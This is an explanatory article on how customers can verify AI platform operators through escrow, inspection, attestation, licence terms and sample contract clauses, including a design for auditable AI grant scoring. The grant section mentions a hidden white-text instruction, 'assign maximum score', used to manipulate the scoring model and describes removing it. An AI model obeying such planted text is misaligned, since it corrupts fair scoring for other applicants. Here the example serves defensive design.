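Two older arrangements also keep code secret. In escrow, the operator deposits its source code and build instructions with a third party, which releases them to the customer after an agreed event, such as the operator's bankruptcy. In a confidential inspection, approved experts read the code after agreeing not to disclose it.

| Arrangement | Who examines the code | What the customer learns | Main weakness |
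|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Anyone | Whatever readers find and report | Perhaps nobody reads it |
| Attestable Audit | Public testing software | The results of specified tests on the source of the running program | The tests may miss what matters |
| Escrow | Often nobody, until its release | That a copy exists if the operator fails | The copy may be incomplete or out of date |
| Confidential inspection | A few approved experts | The experts' conclusions | The experts may see different code from what runs |

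Britain's inspection of Huawei's telephone equipment illustrates the last weakness. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because Huawei's build process made it hard to confirm that the inspected code had produced the software used in British networks. An attestable build would address this problem, provided the inspectors published the hash of the source they had read.

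Human experts can still do things that an automatic auditor can't do reliably, such as noticing that a server keeps conversations the operator promised to delete. But while Attestable Audit proves that specified tests ran, an expert's signature proves only that the expert signed, so customers can't tell how carefully the expert looked.

Putting code in escrow can help keep a service available if its operator stops running it, but it doesn't show how the operator behaves today. For an AI platform, the deposit also has to include the weights, prompts and production settings, and someone should regularly try to start the service from it.

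### A grant agency with a secret rubric

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a design for a public agency to prove how its AI helps score grant applications while keeping the system secret. If applicants knew the exact scoring instructions, or rubric, they could write for the model instead of improving their research. But an applicant who loses needs a way to check that the agency used the rubric it had approved.

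When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt and software, and enters the list in a public log. Each application then goes through these stages:

1. The agency records the hash of the submitted file.
2. Software extracts the readable text and removes hidden material. An applicant might, for example, have written "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. The software records anything suspicious that it finds.
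3. A TEE loads the approved model and rubric, and the hardware measures them.
4. The model scores the text and gives reasons.
5. The TEE signs a record with the hashes of the file, the cleaned text and the scores, as well as the measurement and the time.
6. A human panel reads the application and the model's scores, and makes the decision.

If an applicant appeals against a low score, the appeals board can check that the recorded file is the one she sent, that the approved model and rubric were used, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. The board can do this without showing her the rubric or having to trust the agency's computer staff.

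The record can't show that the score was fair. Bicakci states that a biased model or a poor rubric would produce equally valid records. The board would need separate evidence of fairness, such as tests on past applications or an expert's confidential reading of the rubric.

The cleaning stage is the best candidate for public code. It runs outside the TEE, so hardware attestation doesn't cover it. If the software dropped a page of the proposal, the hash of the shortened text would still be valid. To detect the omission, the board would have to repeat the cleaning and compare the results, which requires the code. Publishing that code would reveal nothing about the scoring, although it would help people look for ways to hide instructions from the cleaning software.

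The secrecy will also become less effective over time, because applicants receive reports of their scores, and a university that submits hundreds of proposals could compare these reports and work out what the model scores highly. An agency could reasonably publish its criteria and their relative importance, as funders often do already, and keep only the detailed prompts and the model secret.

Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency controls the list of approved hashes, since it could approve a bad change and then truthfully report that the approved version ran. He would prefer an independent body to hold the list. His paper presents a design but no working system, and he advises agencies to measure the overhead themselves.

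### When the licence changes

An operator can meet an open-source condition when it signs a contract and fail it a year later. The chat interface Open WebUI, for example, stopped being open source in April 2025, when it began requiring larger installations to keep its name and logo. Versions up to 0.6.5 are under the BSD licence, which has no such requirement.

Suppose a city with 400 staff had put its own name on version 0.6.5. It could keep using that version as it was. But to install later versions, including any security fixes in them, it would have to restore the Open WebUI branding, negotiate, or pay. Alternatively, it could maintain the old version itself or find other users to share the work.

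Changing a project's license or closing its code doesn't normally cancel rights people already have. Rights under the AGPL are irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions. An owner can still put new terms on the next version or stop publishing, as Cal.com did in 2026. Under the AGPL, a company needs permission from outside contributors before it can close code they own. Many companies get this permission in advance through a contributor agreement, so a buyer should check whether the project has one and what it allows.

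A contract can deal with the risk by locking in the licence for every version released during its term and requiring security fixes for a period after any change. It should also require the operator to give the customer a complete copy of each version, because a right to use old code is worthless if the only copy has disappeared.

### Sample terms and evidence

Each term below comes with evidence that the customer, or someone acting for the customer, can examine. The time limits are only examples.

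| Term | Evidence that the operator has met it |
|---|---|
| The operator will list every component that handles the customer's requests, and mark each as public, open to inspection or secret. | A dated list, which a reviewer has compared with the path of a test request |
| The operator will publish the source of each public component within one day of its use in production, or within 14 days for a security fix. | A public log with the commit, the program's hash, and the times when the version started and stopped running |
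| The operator will make each program reproducible or build it in an attestable build service. | A matching hash from an independent rebuilder, or a valid build certificate, with a copy of the program held outside the operator's control |
| The operator will process requests only on servers that run a logged program. | Attestation reports saved by the customer's software, and a test in which that software refuses a server with the wrong measurement |
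| The operator will give 30 days' notice before changing the weights, their number format or the system prompt. | Separate hashes for each in the attestation, which change only after a notice |
| The operator will not use a remote setting to collect more data without the customer's consent. | Traffic captures with marked files, repeated after each update and on several accounts |
| The operator will submit secret components to tests that the customer chooses, and disclose every attempt. | Audit certificates and a complete log of attempts, or a signed expert report that names the source's hash |
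| The customer may keep using every version it receives under the original licence, with security fixes for 24 months after any licence change. | An archived copy of each version with its licence, and dated fixes that install on it |
| The customer may run the platform elsewhere if the operator fails or ends the service. | A yearly trial in which another company starts the service from the deposited files and it passes an agreed set of requests |

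The contract should also specify what happens when evidence is missing. The operator may benefit from keeping poor records if the customer has to prove misconduct. Requiring the operator to prove compliance means that a missing log entry or a failed rebuild can count as a breach if the operator does not fix it within a short period. For serious or repeated failures, the customer needs the right to leave without penalty and take its data.

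A small customer probably can't negotiate all nine terms. It could start by asking for the list of components, notice of changes and the yearly trial, none of which requires special hardware. If it sends confidential data, it should choose an operator that already offers attestation, since no operator is likely to rebuild its servers for one small contract.
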